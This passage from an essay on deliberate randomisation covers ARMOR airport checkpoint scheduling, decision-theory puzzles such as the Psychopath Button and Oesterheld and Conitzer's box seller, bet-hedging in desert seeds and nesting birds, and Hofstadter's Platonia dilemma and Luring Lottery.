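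One evaluation of ARMOR used calculations with two types of attacker to compare its plan with a uniform plan, which gave every possible action the same probability. With one checkpoint and a 90 per cent chance that the attacker was of the second type, ARMOR's plan scored −1.72 and the uniform plan −2.112. The difference was larger for dog patrols. On a Friday, ARMOR's plan scored 1.37 with three dogs, while the uniform plan scored −1.47 even with six. The best probabilities changed very little as the chance of meeting each type of attacker varied between 10 and 90 per cent, which is reassuring because nobody knows the true figure.

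These comparisons show that it matters how one randomises. But the scores come from the same payoffs and assumptions about attackers that ARMOR uses to find its plan, so it was bound to do at least as well as the uniform plan. Pita and colleagues also did not compare ARMOR with the alternating checkpoints it replaced, which would have been a better test of whether randomising was an improvement at all.

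The evidence from the airport is weaker. Records for the same shift in two different weeks show that the police used one checkpoint about 5 per cent of the time in the first week and 24 per cent in the second. This shows that the schedule varied, but not whether it deterred anyone. The police liked the system and no longer had to write the schedules themselves. They also made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedule may not have been responsible for the arrests. Attacks on airports are also so rare that several years without one would prove little.

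More basically, attackers may not behave as the model requires. Someone who has watched the airport only a few times won't know the probabilities, and the best response to his guess may be quite different from the best response to the real ones. A driver who sees a checkpoint ahead in time to turn round can respond to the draw as well as the plan. The random schedule may still disrupt his preparations, but it no longer gives the police the protection they would have if he had to choose a road without knowing where they were.

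## Two cases with a safe option

The Damascus traveller has no safe option. In the two cases below, the chooser can decline to play and lose nothing, so choosing at random helps only if its expected payoff is above zero. It helps when the danger depends on a seller's guess, but not when the danger depends on what kind of person the chooser is.

### The Psychopath Button

The philosopher Andy Egan published the Psychopath Button case in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he cares far more about staying alive. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath and that almost nobody but a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not turn him into one.

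| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is sane |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the probability that Paul is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. The evidential formula gives

V(press) = 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85

V(refrain) = 0

so he should leave the button alone. Functional decision theory agrees, at least if being a psychopath consists in how one would act, as Soares and Levinstein assume. If Paul's decision procedure told him to press, he would be a psychopath.

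The causal formula uses Paul's present probability s that he is a psychopath:

U(press) = −90s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 100s

So pressing looks better than refraining whenever s is below 0.1. If Paul expects to refrain, s is 0.05 and pressing is worth 5. Egan concluded that Paul should press under causal decision theory, and rejected the theory because pressing seemed clearly wrong. According to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), the button is the most prominent of several such cases, which have led philosophers to modify the theory in many ways or give it up.

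### The balance point and what it costs

If Paul decides to press, he will change his mind, because s rises to 0.95 and pressing is then worth −85. If x is his probability of pressing, then

s = 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.9x

U(press) = 5 − 90x

The two options are equally good when x = 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. Paul then thinks he has a one in ten chance of being a psychopath. Deliberation of the kind Skyrms described ends at this value of x.

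Arntzenius uses this to defend causal decision theory. Paul would regret a firm decision either way, but if he ends his deliberation with a mixed decision, pressing with probability 1/18, both options are worth 0 to him. The mixture is worth 0 too, by the averaging argument, so he has nothing to regret. Arntzenius uses "mixed decision" to mean only Paul's opinion about what he will do, since people rarely have a suitable chance device in their heads. (Arntzenius calls Paul "Johnny" and uses slightly different numbers. He says the options balance at a probability of 10/110, but the correct value for his numbers is 10/99.)

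On this account Paul will very probably leave the button alone, which is why Soares and Levinstein say that the causal approach gets the case "close to right". But on the evidential calculation, even a small chance of pressing lowers the expected value. The mixture is worth −85/18, or about −4.7, while refraining is worth 0. In 1,800 choices of this kind, Paul would press 100 times. In about 95 of those he would be a psychopath and die, and in the other five he would get the world he wanted.

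### Plommer's objection

A causal decision theorist might reply that −4.7 is an evidential figure and that the mixture is really worth 0. Plommer argues that causal decision theorists have to accept −4.7 too.

He explains why with a bet on pets. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a fair coin to decide whether both will be cats or both will be dogs. You will win or lose $100 by betting on Tim's species, and a bet on either species is fair. Your friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are certain to lose this bet, because the brothers are the same species. Averaging two fair bets gives a fair bet only if whatever picks between them is independent of whatever decides who wins.

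Paul's mixture has the same fault. If he is much more likely to press when he is a psychopath, the event that picks his act is not independent of the event that decides whether pressing will kill him. Once he is sure that he will follow the plan, the plan can be worth no more to him than the results he expects from it:

(1/18) × (−85) + (17/18) × 0 = −4.7

At that point he still thinks he is 90% likely to be sane, so pressing outright is worth 0 to him. Refraining outright is also worth 0. He would rather do either than go on with the mixture, so the mixture isn't ratifiable. Plommer proves that no mixture is ratifiable in any two-option case of this kind, provided that neither pure option is ratifiable and that the act itself, however the chooser arrives at it, is evidence about the state of the world. This includes Damascus if Death can foresee the draw, so the matching mixture is ratifiable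 there only if he can't.

Paul's case may be different, because his plan might be evidence about his mental health while the result of a coin toss is not. If he settled on pressing with probability x, the chance that he is a psychopath would then be 0.05 + 0.9x however the coin landed, and the plan would be worth x(5 − 90x). At x = 1/18 this is 0, as Arntzenius wants, and at x = 1/36 it is about 0.07. Plommer answers that this contradicts the story, in which Paul takes the act of pressing as evidence that he is a psychopath. He adds that it doesn't much matter whether another version of Paul has such a coin, since his argument is about the version in which the act is evidence. That seems fair, because Arntzenius offers his theory as a general one, so it has to deal with that version too.

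### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Joyce's defence of the theory does not depend on the mixture. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce argues that Egan misapplied the theory by making people choose before they had processed all their information about what their acts would cause. As in Damascus, the first calculation is not yet a reason to act. Joyce makes this point in a talk by distinguishing two principles. Causal decision theory requires Paul to *evaluate* his options by his present beliefs, but it does not require him to *act* on every such evaluation.

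This answers the charge that causal decision theory orders Paul to press. It doesn't fully satisfy Egan, who thought that refraining was the only rational choice. At the balance point, Joyce permits Paul to do either, although people who press lose 85 on average. Plommer tentatively accepts this, but says Joyce is wrong to permit the mixture as well. He also points out that Paul, like the traveller on the road to Aleppo, will want to stop as soon as he notices his finger moving towards the button.

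The balance point depends on which of the chooser's beliefs stay fixed during deliberation. Joyce shows this with an assassin who has a tyrant in his sights. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and holding fire is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but makes their hands shake, so they always miss. People without the lesion never miss. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. The assassin reaches a balance when he thinks he has an even chance of having the lesion. If he keeps fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion, as the calculation for Paul does, he will be 60 per cent likely to shoot. If he keeps fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, he will be 40 per cent likely to shoot. Joyce prefers the second method but admits he has no decisive argument for it.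 On the evidential calculation, the assassin loses 3 on average with either mixture.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed argues that, under causal decision theory, Paul should press the button after all. His argument adds a second button, B, to Egan's button, A. B does the same thing for a small fee, but sane people are as willing as psychopaths to press it. Everyone agrees that pressing B is better than doing nothing. If Paul had to press one of the two, the theory would favor A, because it is cheaper whether or not he is a psychopath. So pressing A must be better than doing nothing.

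Schwarz replies in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that A does not have the same value in both choices. When Paul must choose between A and B, he foresees that he will press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath and expects −90. When he can choose between A and doing nothing, he ends up mostly inclined to do nothing, and A is worth 0. (In Schwarz's version only psychopaths press, so Paul settles on a 10 per cent probability of pressing.) The comparison would carry over from one choice to the other only if Paul had the same beliefs about himself in both.

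Ahmed also finds it odd that Paul could be 90 per cent confident of refraining when he is indifferent between his options. Schwarz compares Paul to someone who picks one of two equally good things and is then confident of taking it. He adds that something below conscious reasoning may make the final choice, so that Paul fully controls his state of indecision but controls his finger only with a certain probability. This view is coherent, but it makes the loss harder to excuse. If Paul can control whether he is in a state of mind that gives him a 1/18 chance of pressing or one that gives him no chance, we can ask why he should prefer the first.

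Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against causal decision theory.

### The box seller

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the predictor has a motive to set up the problem. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. She can also predict the result of any coin the buyer could flip.

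A buyer who takes a box finds $3 in it only if she was wrong about him, so on average he gets

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

An evidential decision theorist therefore keeps his money. A causal decision theorist asks how likely each box is to be full, holding the seller's prediction fixed. Let p₀ be his probability that she predicted no purchase, and p₁ and p₂ his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box. The first box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, and likewise for the second:

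P(first box full) = p₀ + p₂

P(second box full) = p₀ + p₁

Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them must be a half or more, and that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 to him. Buying nothing is worth 0, so he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

The seller does not need to be very accurate. If she predicts correctly six times in ten, she can put $2.25 in the box instead of $3. The causal buyer still expects to gain at least 12.5 cents from one of the boxes, and the seller makes an average of 10 cents per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any seller who predicts better than chance can find a prize that works, and they point out that most people are predictable enough for this. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly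 won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

They then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal buyer pays because he knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose an average of 25 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing on both days. Philosophers call a set of deals that is sure to lose money a *Dutch book*, and many consider vulnerability to one a sign of irrationality.

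### Can the causal buyer defend himself?

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer act on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz's own answer is much the same as his answer about the merchant's coin. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer should stay undecided, which earns him a profit on average and leaves him no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can foresee it, he has no stable option, and Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box.

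The intuition is sound, but it doesn't follow from the causal formula. The proof that at least one box is worth at least 50 cents holds whatever the buyer believes, even after deliberating, so refusing never looks best to him. If he has settled on refusing, he should expect both boxes to be full. To rank refusing above buying, Schwarz needs something like the measure he used to compare unstable options in Damascus. That measure gives the evidential values, which are 0 for refusing and −0.25 for buying.

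Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several other ways out:

- A causal decision theorist might say that it is common for plans to change over time. Before the forecaster in Newcomb's problem studies him, he would pay to commit himself to taking one box, and afterwards he takes both. But in that case he has lost his influence over the boxes in the meantime. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.
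- He might follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, but it does not help if the seller simply turns up with the boxes. It can also make his choice in Newcomb's problem depend on whether he had some trivial decision to make beforehand, such as whether to eat a peppermint.
- He might refuse to settle on a single set of probabilities. If he considers one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judges each purchase by the worse of the two, he will buy nothing. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that is better on any probabilities.

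The last of these seems the most promising. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their case "devastating" for the orthodox form of the theory, but in their conclusion they mention this as one of the substantial changes that could save the theory.

Aversion to risk might also help. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* uses it to defend causal decision theorists in a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, which also has an attractive safe option. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that their buyer is neutral about risk. A more cautious buyer, who thinks he has an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1, may prefer to keep his dollar. But a seller who is right three times in four can raise the prize to $3.90 and still make a small profit. The buyer would have to be very cautious to turn down an even chance of gaining $2.90 or losing $1.

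### What a coin changes

Now give the buyer a fair coin that the seller cannot predict, and let him use it to choose a box. Whatever she predicted, she has filled at least one of them. If she filled exactly one, he gets it half the time and earns

0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

on average. If she filled both, he earns $2. The causal buyer's estimate of 50 cents, which is too high for someone she can predict, is correct for someone who tosses the coin. The coin must be reasonably fair, though. If she knows its bias and fills only the box it is less likely to pick, the buyer makes a profit only if the likelier box has a probability below two thirds.

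Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that tossing a coin defeats the seller's scheme, but they do not think this answers the objection to causal decision theory. The theory at most permits tossing the coin when the boxes are equally good. A buyer who breaks such ties alphabetically also follows the theory, and he keeps losing money. A version of the theory that requires ratifiable choices does better, because tossing the fair coin is the only ratifiable choice.

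The seller could respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. A buyer who had settled on tossing would then rather buy nothing, and one who had settled on buying nothing would rather buy a box, so again no choice is ratifiable. She could instead watch the buyer and empty the boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so the causal buyer would go back to choosing a box himself. Oesterheld and Conitzer think detecting a coin toss is at least as realistic as predicting a choice. But in both versions the seller is punishing the use of a coin, and the buyer can still avoid a loss by declining.

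Paul's coin does not have to fool anyone, because nobody in his story is trying to guess what he will do. How it lands is no evidence about him, but his willingness to let it kill every psychopath may well be. Suppose that a proportion c of the people who would use such a coin are psychopaths. A coin that presses the button with probability r is then worth

r(10 − 100c)

to him. If the people willing to use it are as likely to be psychopaths as those who press the button themselves, a coin with a 1/18 chance of pressing costs him the same 4.7 as before. He does better than by refraining only if fewer than one in ten of them are psychopaths, and what helps him then is that he is probably sane. The buyer gains from his coin whatever kind of person he is, because all the seller needed to know was which box he would take.

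## Seeds, nests and disasters that strike everyone at once

Unlike Death, bad weather does not depend on a prediction of what anyone will do. A drought is no more likely because a seed has germinated, so hiding one's choice is useless, and the averaging argument applies to any single plant or animal. Random behaviour can still help a line of descendants survive many years of unpredictable weather, even though it lowers each individual's prospects.

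### Seeds that stay in the soil

An annual plant lives for one season and leaves only seeds. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen (1966) worked out what fraction of them should germinate each year. Seeds that germinate produce a new crop whose size depends on the weather, while dormant seeds produce nothing that year and some die in the soil.

Rees (1994) explains why it doesn't work for a plant's seeds to all germinate at once, or never to germinate, where reproduction fails completely in some years. Germinating all at once gives the highest average growth rate, but the plant's line ends in the first failed year. The line also dies out if the seeds never germinate, because dormant seeds don't last for ever.

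Suppose that half of all years are good, that a germinating seed leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that 80 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, each leaves five seeds on average, but the first bad year leaves no seeds at all. If 46 per cent germinate, the number of seeds grows fivefold in a good year and falls to 43 per cent of its previous level in a bad one. The average is lower, at 2.7 seeds for each old one, but a good year and a bad year together more than double the number of seeds, a growth rate of about 47 per cent a year.

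More generally, let p be the probability of a good year, Y the number of seeds that a germinating seed leaves in one, and s the fraction of dormant seeds that survive. When bad years yield nothing, the best fraction to germinate is

(pY − s)/(Y − s),

as long as this is above zero. It gets close to p when good years are very productive.

William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called this kind of random variation *adaptive coin-flipping* in 1982. Biologists also use the broader term *bet-hedging* for any strategy that accepts fewer offspring on average in return for less variation from year to year. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) compares the two ways to do this. Every individual can be a generalist that copes fairly well with any weather, or individuals can differ, each suited to one kind of weather. Only the second resembles a mixed strategy, and the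 "coin" may be just chance differences in how seeds develop.

The blog post *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) compares the mathematics to that of investment. An investor can divide her savings between two companies, but a bird cannot split her nest between two places, so a lineage can spread its risks only if its members nest in different places.

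### The valley and the plateau

Brennan and Lo (2012) use nests as their example in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*. Each parent chooses whether to nest in a valley or on a plateau. In a dry year, which has probability 0.75, young in the valley thrive in the shade near the streams, while those on the plateau die of heat and thirst. In a wet year the valley floods and only the young on the plateau live. A parent has three surviving young if it chose the right place and none otherwise. Parents reproduce once, and their young inherit their probability of choosing the valley.

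A parent that nests in the valley has 2.25 surviving young on average, compared with 0.75 for one that nests on the plateau. But if the whole line always nests in the valley, the first flood ends it. The line's chance of lasting ten years is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 0.056.

If each parent instead chooses the valley with probability 0.75, the average falls to 1.875 young per parent. In a large population, however, about three quarters of the nests are in the valley every year, so the population is multiplied by 2.25 in a dry year and by 0.75 in a wet one. Three dry years and one wet year multiply it by 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.75, or about 8.5. A constant yearly factor of about 1.71, the fourth root of 8.5, would give the same result. This is the *geometric mean* of the yearly factors, and it determines long-run growth because each year's factor multiplies the population left by the year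 before.

| Probability of choosing the valley | Average young per parent | Long-run growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.875 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0 |

The line in the first row shrinks in the long run, although its parents average more than one surviving young. After ten years, the expected size of the all-valley line in the last row is about 3,325 for every original parent, compared with about 537 for the line that mixes at 0.75. But the larger figure comes from a 5.6 per cent chance of 59,049 descendants and a 94.4 per cent chance of none.

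Brennan and Lo also simulated the five lines, starting each with ten parents. The all-valley line reached 15,943,230 members in generation 13 and was extinct in generation 14. By generation 25, the line that mixed at 0.75 had about 174 million members, the line at 0.9 about 7 million, and the line at 0.5 about 61,000. The line at 0.2 had died out by generation 22.

These figures overstate the usual difference, because the lines did not all have the same weather. In generation 7 the all-valley line tripled, which requires a dry year, but the line at 0.9 fell from 2,766 to 834, as it would in a wet year. The line at 0.75 seems to have had at most three wet years in 25, when about six would be normal. With ordinary luck it would have reached six or seven million. But the ranking of the mixed plans follows from their growth rates and doesn't depend on the simulation.

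### Why matching the weather is best

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, derive the best plan mathematically. Let p be the probability of a dry year and f the probability that a parent chooses the valley. A large population is multiplied by 3f in a dry year and by 3(1 − f) in a wet one. Taking logarithms turns the product of the yearly factors into a sum, and over a long time a proportion p of the years are dry. The average yearly growth of the logarithm is therefore

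g(f) = p log(3f) + (1 − p) log(3(1 − f))

= log 3 + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

At the maximum the slope of g is zero:

p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

This gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)f, and so f = p. The slope falls as f rises, so this is the only maximum. A line grows fastest if its members choose the valley exactly as often as the valley is the right choice, a rule called *probability matching*.

The 3 doesn't affect the best value of f, but it does determine whether the line grows. When p is 0.75, even the matching line will shrink unless a parent in the right place has more than about 1.75 surviving young.

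Exact matching also depends on the wrong choice being fatal. Suppose instead that one nest in six escapes the flood or the heat, so that parents who choose the wrong place average 0.5 surviving young. Wet years then set back a line that always chooses the valley but don't wipe it out, and the best probability of choosing the valley rises to 0.85. If one nest in three escapes, the best probability rises to 1, and mixing no longer helps.

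Reducing variation also doesn't always help. It helps when the yearly factors vary only a little, because the geometric mean is then roughly the ordinary mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean. But *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) points out that this can fail when the distribution has a long upper tail. Suppose one population is multiplied by 1 or 3 with equal probability each year, and another is multiplied by 1.6 in nine years out of ten and by 5.6 in the tenth. Both have a mean factor of 2, and the second has the larger variance. Yet the second has a long-run factor of 1.81, compared with 1.73 for the first, because its variation comes from rare good years rather than bad ones.

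### When each nest has its own flood

The case for mixing depends on the flood being a *shared risk*, one that strikes everyone who made the same choice. Suppose instead that the valley has many separate streams, and each nest there has an independent one-in-four chance of flooding, while each nest on the plateau has an independent three-in-four chance of drying out. Any one parent's prospects are the same as before.

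In a large population, about three quarters of the valley nests now survive every year. The population is multiplied each year by

3[0.75f + 0.25(1 − f)] = 0.75 + 1.5f,

which is greatest when f is 1. A line that always nests in the valley grows 2.25-fold a year, and the matching line only 1.875-fold. With ten nests in the valley, the chance of losing all of them in one year is less than one in a million. When the flood was shared, it was one in four.

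Brennan and Lo prove in general that when risks are separate, the plan that makes a line grow fastest also gives each individual the most young on average, so the advantage of mixing disappears. A population also grows faster when risks are separate. In their example, one choice succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. After 50 generations, a population facing separate risks would be about 3,325 times as large as one facing shared risks, if each follows its best plan.

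Most real dangers are partly shared. In the earlier example, the flood struck all the nests at once, but each nest had its own chance of escaping. In a large population only the average of that luck matters, so the best plan could be calculated using an average of half an offspring per nest.

### What the individual gives up

For a single parent, the chance of having any surviving young is

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

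or 0.25 + 0.5f with these numbers. This is a straight line in f, so a parent who wants surviving young should simply choose the valley. Following the matching plan lowers her chance from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

Once we ask about more than one parent, the graph is no longer straight. If two parents choose separately, the chance that at least one of them has surviving young is

1 − p(1 − f)² − (1 − p)f².

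This is 75 per cent if both always choose the valley and about 81 per cent if each chooses it with probability 0.75. The squares appear because the line loses everything only if both parents are in the wrong place. Long-run growth is not linear in f either, because it depends on logarithms.

Cooper and Kaplan interpreted coin-flipping as a form of altruism. On that view, a parent who nests on the plateau would be making a sacrifice for the others. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, objects that the geometric-mean principle is about a population, and looks for a measure of success that an individual could be said to maximise.

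One such measure is the number of young a parent has divided by the average for all parents that year. In a matching population the average parent has 2.25 young in a dry year, so a valley parent's three are 1.33 times the average. In a wet year the average is only 0.75, so a plateau parent's three are four times the average. Weighting these by the probabilities of dry and wet years gives 0.75 × 1.33 = 1 for the valley and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the plateau. The two sites are equally good by this measure, and Brennan and Lo show that this is true whenever the best plan is mixed.

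If 90 per cent of the parents chose the valley, the plateau would be three times as good by this measure. So the more popular one site is, the more attractive the other becomes, much as in Damascus, except that the neighbours' choices produce the effect instead of a forecaster. On this view a plateau parent isn't sacrificing anything, because her young will make up a larger share of the next generation if the flood comes. But at the matching point no parent has a positive reason to randomise. An inherited tendency to choose at random still succeeds, but only because many relatives share it and make different draws.

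Brennan and Lo suggest that this may explain a well-known human habit. When people guess a series of tosses of a biased coin, they tend to guess heads about as often as it comes up. If the coin lands heads three times in four, they are right 62.5 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing heads would make them right 75 per cent of the time. Experimenters have also found this habit, called probability matching, in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and other primates. The model shows that natural selection could produce the habit, but not that it did. In the model, exact matching evolves only where the wrong choice is almost always disastrous for everyone who makes it, and it is hard to say how often our ancestors faced such choices.

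### Evidence from desert plants

The best field evidence comes from winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert, where rainfall varies greatly. If Cohen was right, species whose success after germination varies more from year to year should keep more of their seeds in the soil. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* reports 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona that fit this prediction. Rainfall in the growing season drove the variation in reproduction, and in species more sensitive to it, a smaller fraction of seeds germinated.

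Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable tested the theory more directly in 2014. They used the long-term field records to build a population model for each of 12 species, calculated the germination fraction that natural selection should favour, and compared it with the fraction that actually germinated. The two agreed well only in models that included competition between plants, unlike the model for the nests, in which crowding has no effect. Comparing the fractions is a much stronger test than checking whether some seeds stay dormant, since almost any theory could allow for that.

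The comparison between species still doesn't show whether large seed banks evolved as protection against variable success above ground or allowed that variation to evolve. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* proposes the second explanation. A species that already has a large store of seeds can survive very bad years, so mutations that make its success above ground more variable can spread. Both processes could be at work, and a survey of living species can't easily separate them.

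It is also hard to tell whether the seeds are behaving randomly. They might be responding to a cue, such as the amount or timing of rain. Suppose some birds could sense perfectly whether the year would be wet. All of them would nest in the valley in dry years and on the plateau in wet years, and the population would triple every year without any randomising. Yet over many years three quarters of the nests would be in the valley, as in the matching population. An observer who recorded only the overall proportion could not tell the two populations apart. She would have to check whether birds nested in both places in the same year.

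Most cues are imperfect, so it can help to use them and hedge as well. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extended his model to organisms that receive some information about coming conditions. In the nesting example, suppose that clouds appear before 80 per cent of wet years and 20 per cent of dry ones. The best plan is to match the updated probabilities, choosing the valley with probability 0.43 after clouds and 0.92 after a clear sky. This raises the long-run growth factor from 1.71 to 1.98. The overall proportion of nests in the valley is again 75 per cent.

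Real seeds seem to do something similar. Gremer, Kimball and Venable's *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (2016) modelled when seeds of 12 species should germinate, both within a season and from one year to the next. It found that hedging helped on both timescales. The plants also gained by adjusting their germination to conditions, but they did this imperfectly, so they still needed to hedge.

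A single mechanism could let a plant both respond to rain and hedge. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* (2021) describes models in which seeds differ in the temperature and amount of water they need to germinate. A light shower might then start a few seeds and heavy rain many more. The plant's response to rain depends on where these thresholds lie, and its hedging depends on how widely they are spread. A researcher can test for hedging by keeping seeds from one parent in the same good conditions and seeing whether some stay dormant. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (2024) distinguishes these dormant seeds, which may wait for another year, from seeds that germinate at different times in one season. Spreading germination over a single season may save some seeds from a short dry spell, but a drought that lasts all season can still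 kill them all.

*Long‐term seed bank persistence in a stochastic desert environment* (2023) reports more direct counts of the seeds that stay in the soil. After a mass germination in the spring of 2005, one desert site still held 310 viable seeds per square metre and another held 28, so a reserve remained even after an unusually favourable season. Most of the non-viable seeds were empty coats left by germination, which means the store had lost more seeds to germination than to decay. Because seed density differed tenfold between the sites and was patchy within them, any single germination fraction describes a species only roughly.

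*Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode* (2025) argues that bet-hedging also occurs in an animal, a worm that lives on carrots. It treats bet-hedging as an adaptation to environments without reliable cues, so in animals, as in plants, researchers have to rule out a hidden cue before attributing the variation to chance.

### Small populations and wider disasters

The matching rule assumes a population large enough for the proportion of nests in the valley to stay close to 0.75, which may not hold with only ten parents. The chance that all ten draw the valley is 0.056, and a flood that year would then destroy every nest. The chance of both happening in a given year is about 1.4 per cent.

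So few parents would be safer if each chose the valley with probability 0.53 instead of matching. This gives the best chance that at least one nest survives this year, and reduces the danger of the population ending at once to less than 0.1 per cent. However, they would have fewer young on average. If they could agree to put eight nests in the valley and two on the plateau, they would avoid the danger entirely. Choosing separately at random is a substitute for such an agreement, and groups of people who need at least one member to act sometimes have to rely on it too.

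The matching line in Brennan and Lo's simulation nearly had this problem. It fell to six parents in generation 2, which left it with about a 4.5 per cent chance of dying out in the next year. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) makes the point more generally. The rule that selection maximises the long-run growth rate is not exact for finite populations, and the average growth rate alone is a poor guide to how long a population will last. It is still an open question which hedging strategies natural selection would favour in such populations.

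No mixture of the two sites helps against a disaster that destroys both. If a storm has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing every bird in the valley and on the plateau, the line has at most a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, whatever the value of f. Dormant seeds have an advantage because they spread the risk over time instead of over places. A drought that kills every seedling in a region leaves the dormant seeds alive in the soil, but dormancy does not protect against a disaster that also kills the seeds underground.

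## Groups that must randomise and often fail

The nesting birds do well as long as some of them pick the right place. Other groups succeed only if exactly one member acts, or if every member avoids a mistake. In these groups, choosing at random may be each member's best option, and the group may still fail more than half the time.

### Twenty telegrams

Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his columns for Scientific American, describes the Platonia dilemma. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, each of whom may send him a free telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one of them does, the sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything. The twenty don't know who the others are, the trillionaire will withdraw the offer if anyone tries to find out, and the winner may not share the money.

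If the twenty all reason alike and none of them uses a chance device, they will all send or all stay silent, and either way nobody wins. Hofstadter therefore has each of them roll a die and send a telegram only if it lands on a particular face. Suppose that each of N people sends with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one sends is

Np(1 − p)^(N − 1),

because there are N possible senders and the other N − 1 people must all stay silent. The slope of this expression is N(1 − p)^(N − 2) × (1 − Np), which is zero when p = 1/N. So each of the twenty should roll a twenty-sided die.

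Exactly one person then sends a telegram with probability 0.377. Nobody sends one with probability 0.358, and two or more people do with probability 0.264. The best common plan therefore fails 62 per cent of the time, and each player has a chance of just under 2 per cent of winning the billion. Adding players barely lowers the chance of success, which never falls below 1/e, or about 0.368.

Many people objected to Hofstadter that a player who rolls badly has no reason to follow the result. The objection has some force, because the chance that the other nineteen have all stayed silent is 0.377, so sending anyway would give her that chance of a billion dollars instead of none. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores the roll never really decided to abide by it. For the weak-willed, he imagines a button that rolls the die and, depending on the result, irrevocably sends the telegram or doesn't.

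The button stops people from disobeying, but they still need a reason to press it. On the causal calculation, a player who expects the others to roll their dice does better by sending a telegram without rolling, so rolling is not ratifiable. Hofstadter's case for the die has to rest on his claim that similar reasoners will choose alike.

### The Luring Lottery

In June 1983, Hofstadter tried a similar problem on his readers. The magazine would hold a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard.

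Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about the lottery. He worked out that each of them should roll a die with about 6,667 faces and enter once if it landed on one chosen face. This would produce 1.5 entries on average, a 22 per cent chance of no entries, and an average payout of nearly $520,000. The ideal die has fewer faces than there are players because a second entry only halves the prize, rather than forfeiting it as a second telegram would.

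Hofstadter received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. A single entry was claimed by 1,133 of them, which would have cut the prize to about $883 even if nobody else had entered. Another 33 claimed a million entries, nine claimed a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) and 14 claimed a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers defined numbers so large that he couldn't tell whose was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

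Self-interest explains part of this. If the other entries add up to M, a reader who claims k entries can expect to win

1,000,000k/(k + M)²

on average, which is greatest when k = M. Each reader therefore wants as many entries as everyone else put together. With three or more readers this is impossible for all of them at once, so somebody always has a reason to claim more. But nobody who wanted the money would claim a googolplex of entries, because that alone reduces the prize to nothing. Many of these readers were probably enjoying a contest to name the largest number, so the lottery is poor evidence of what people do when they have something to lose.

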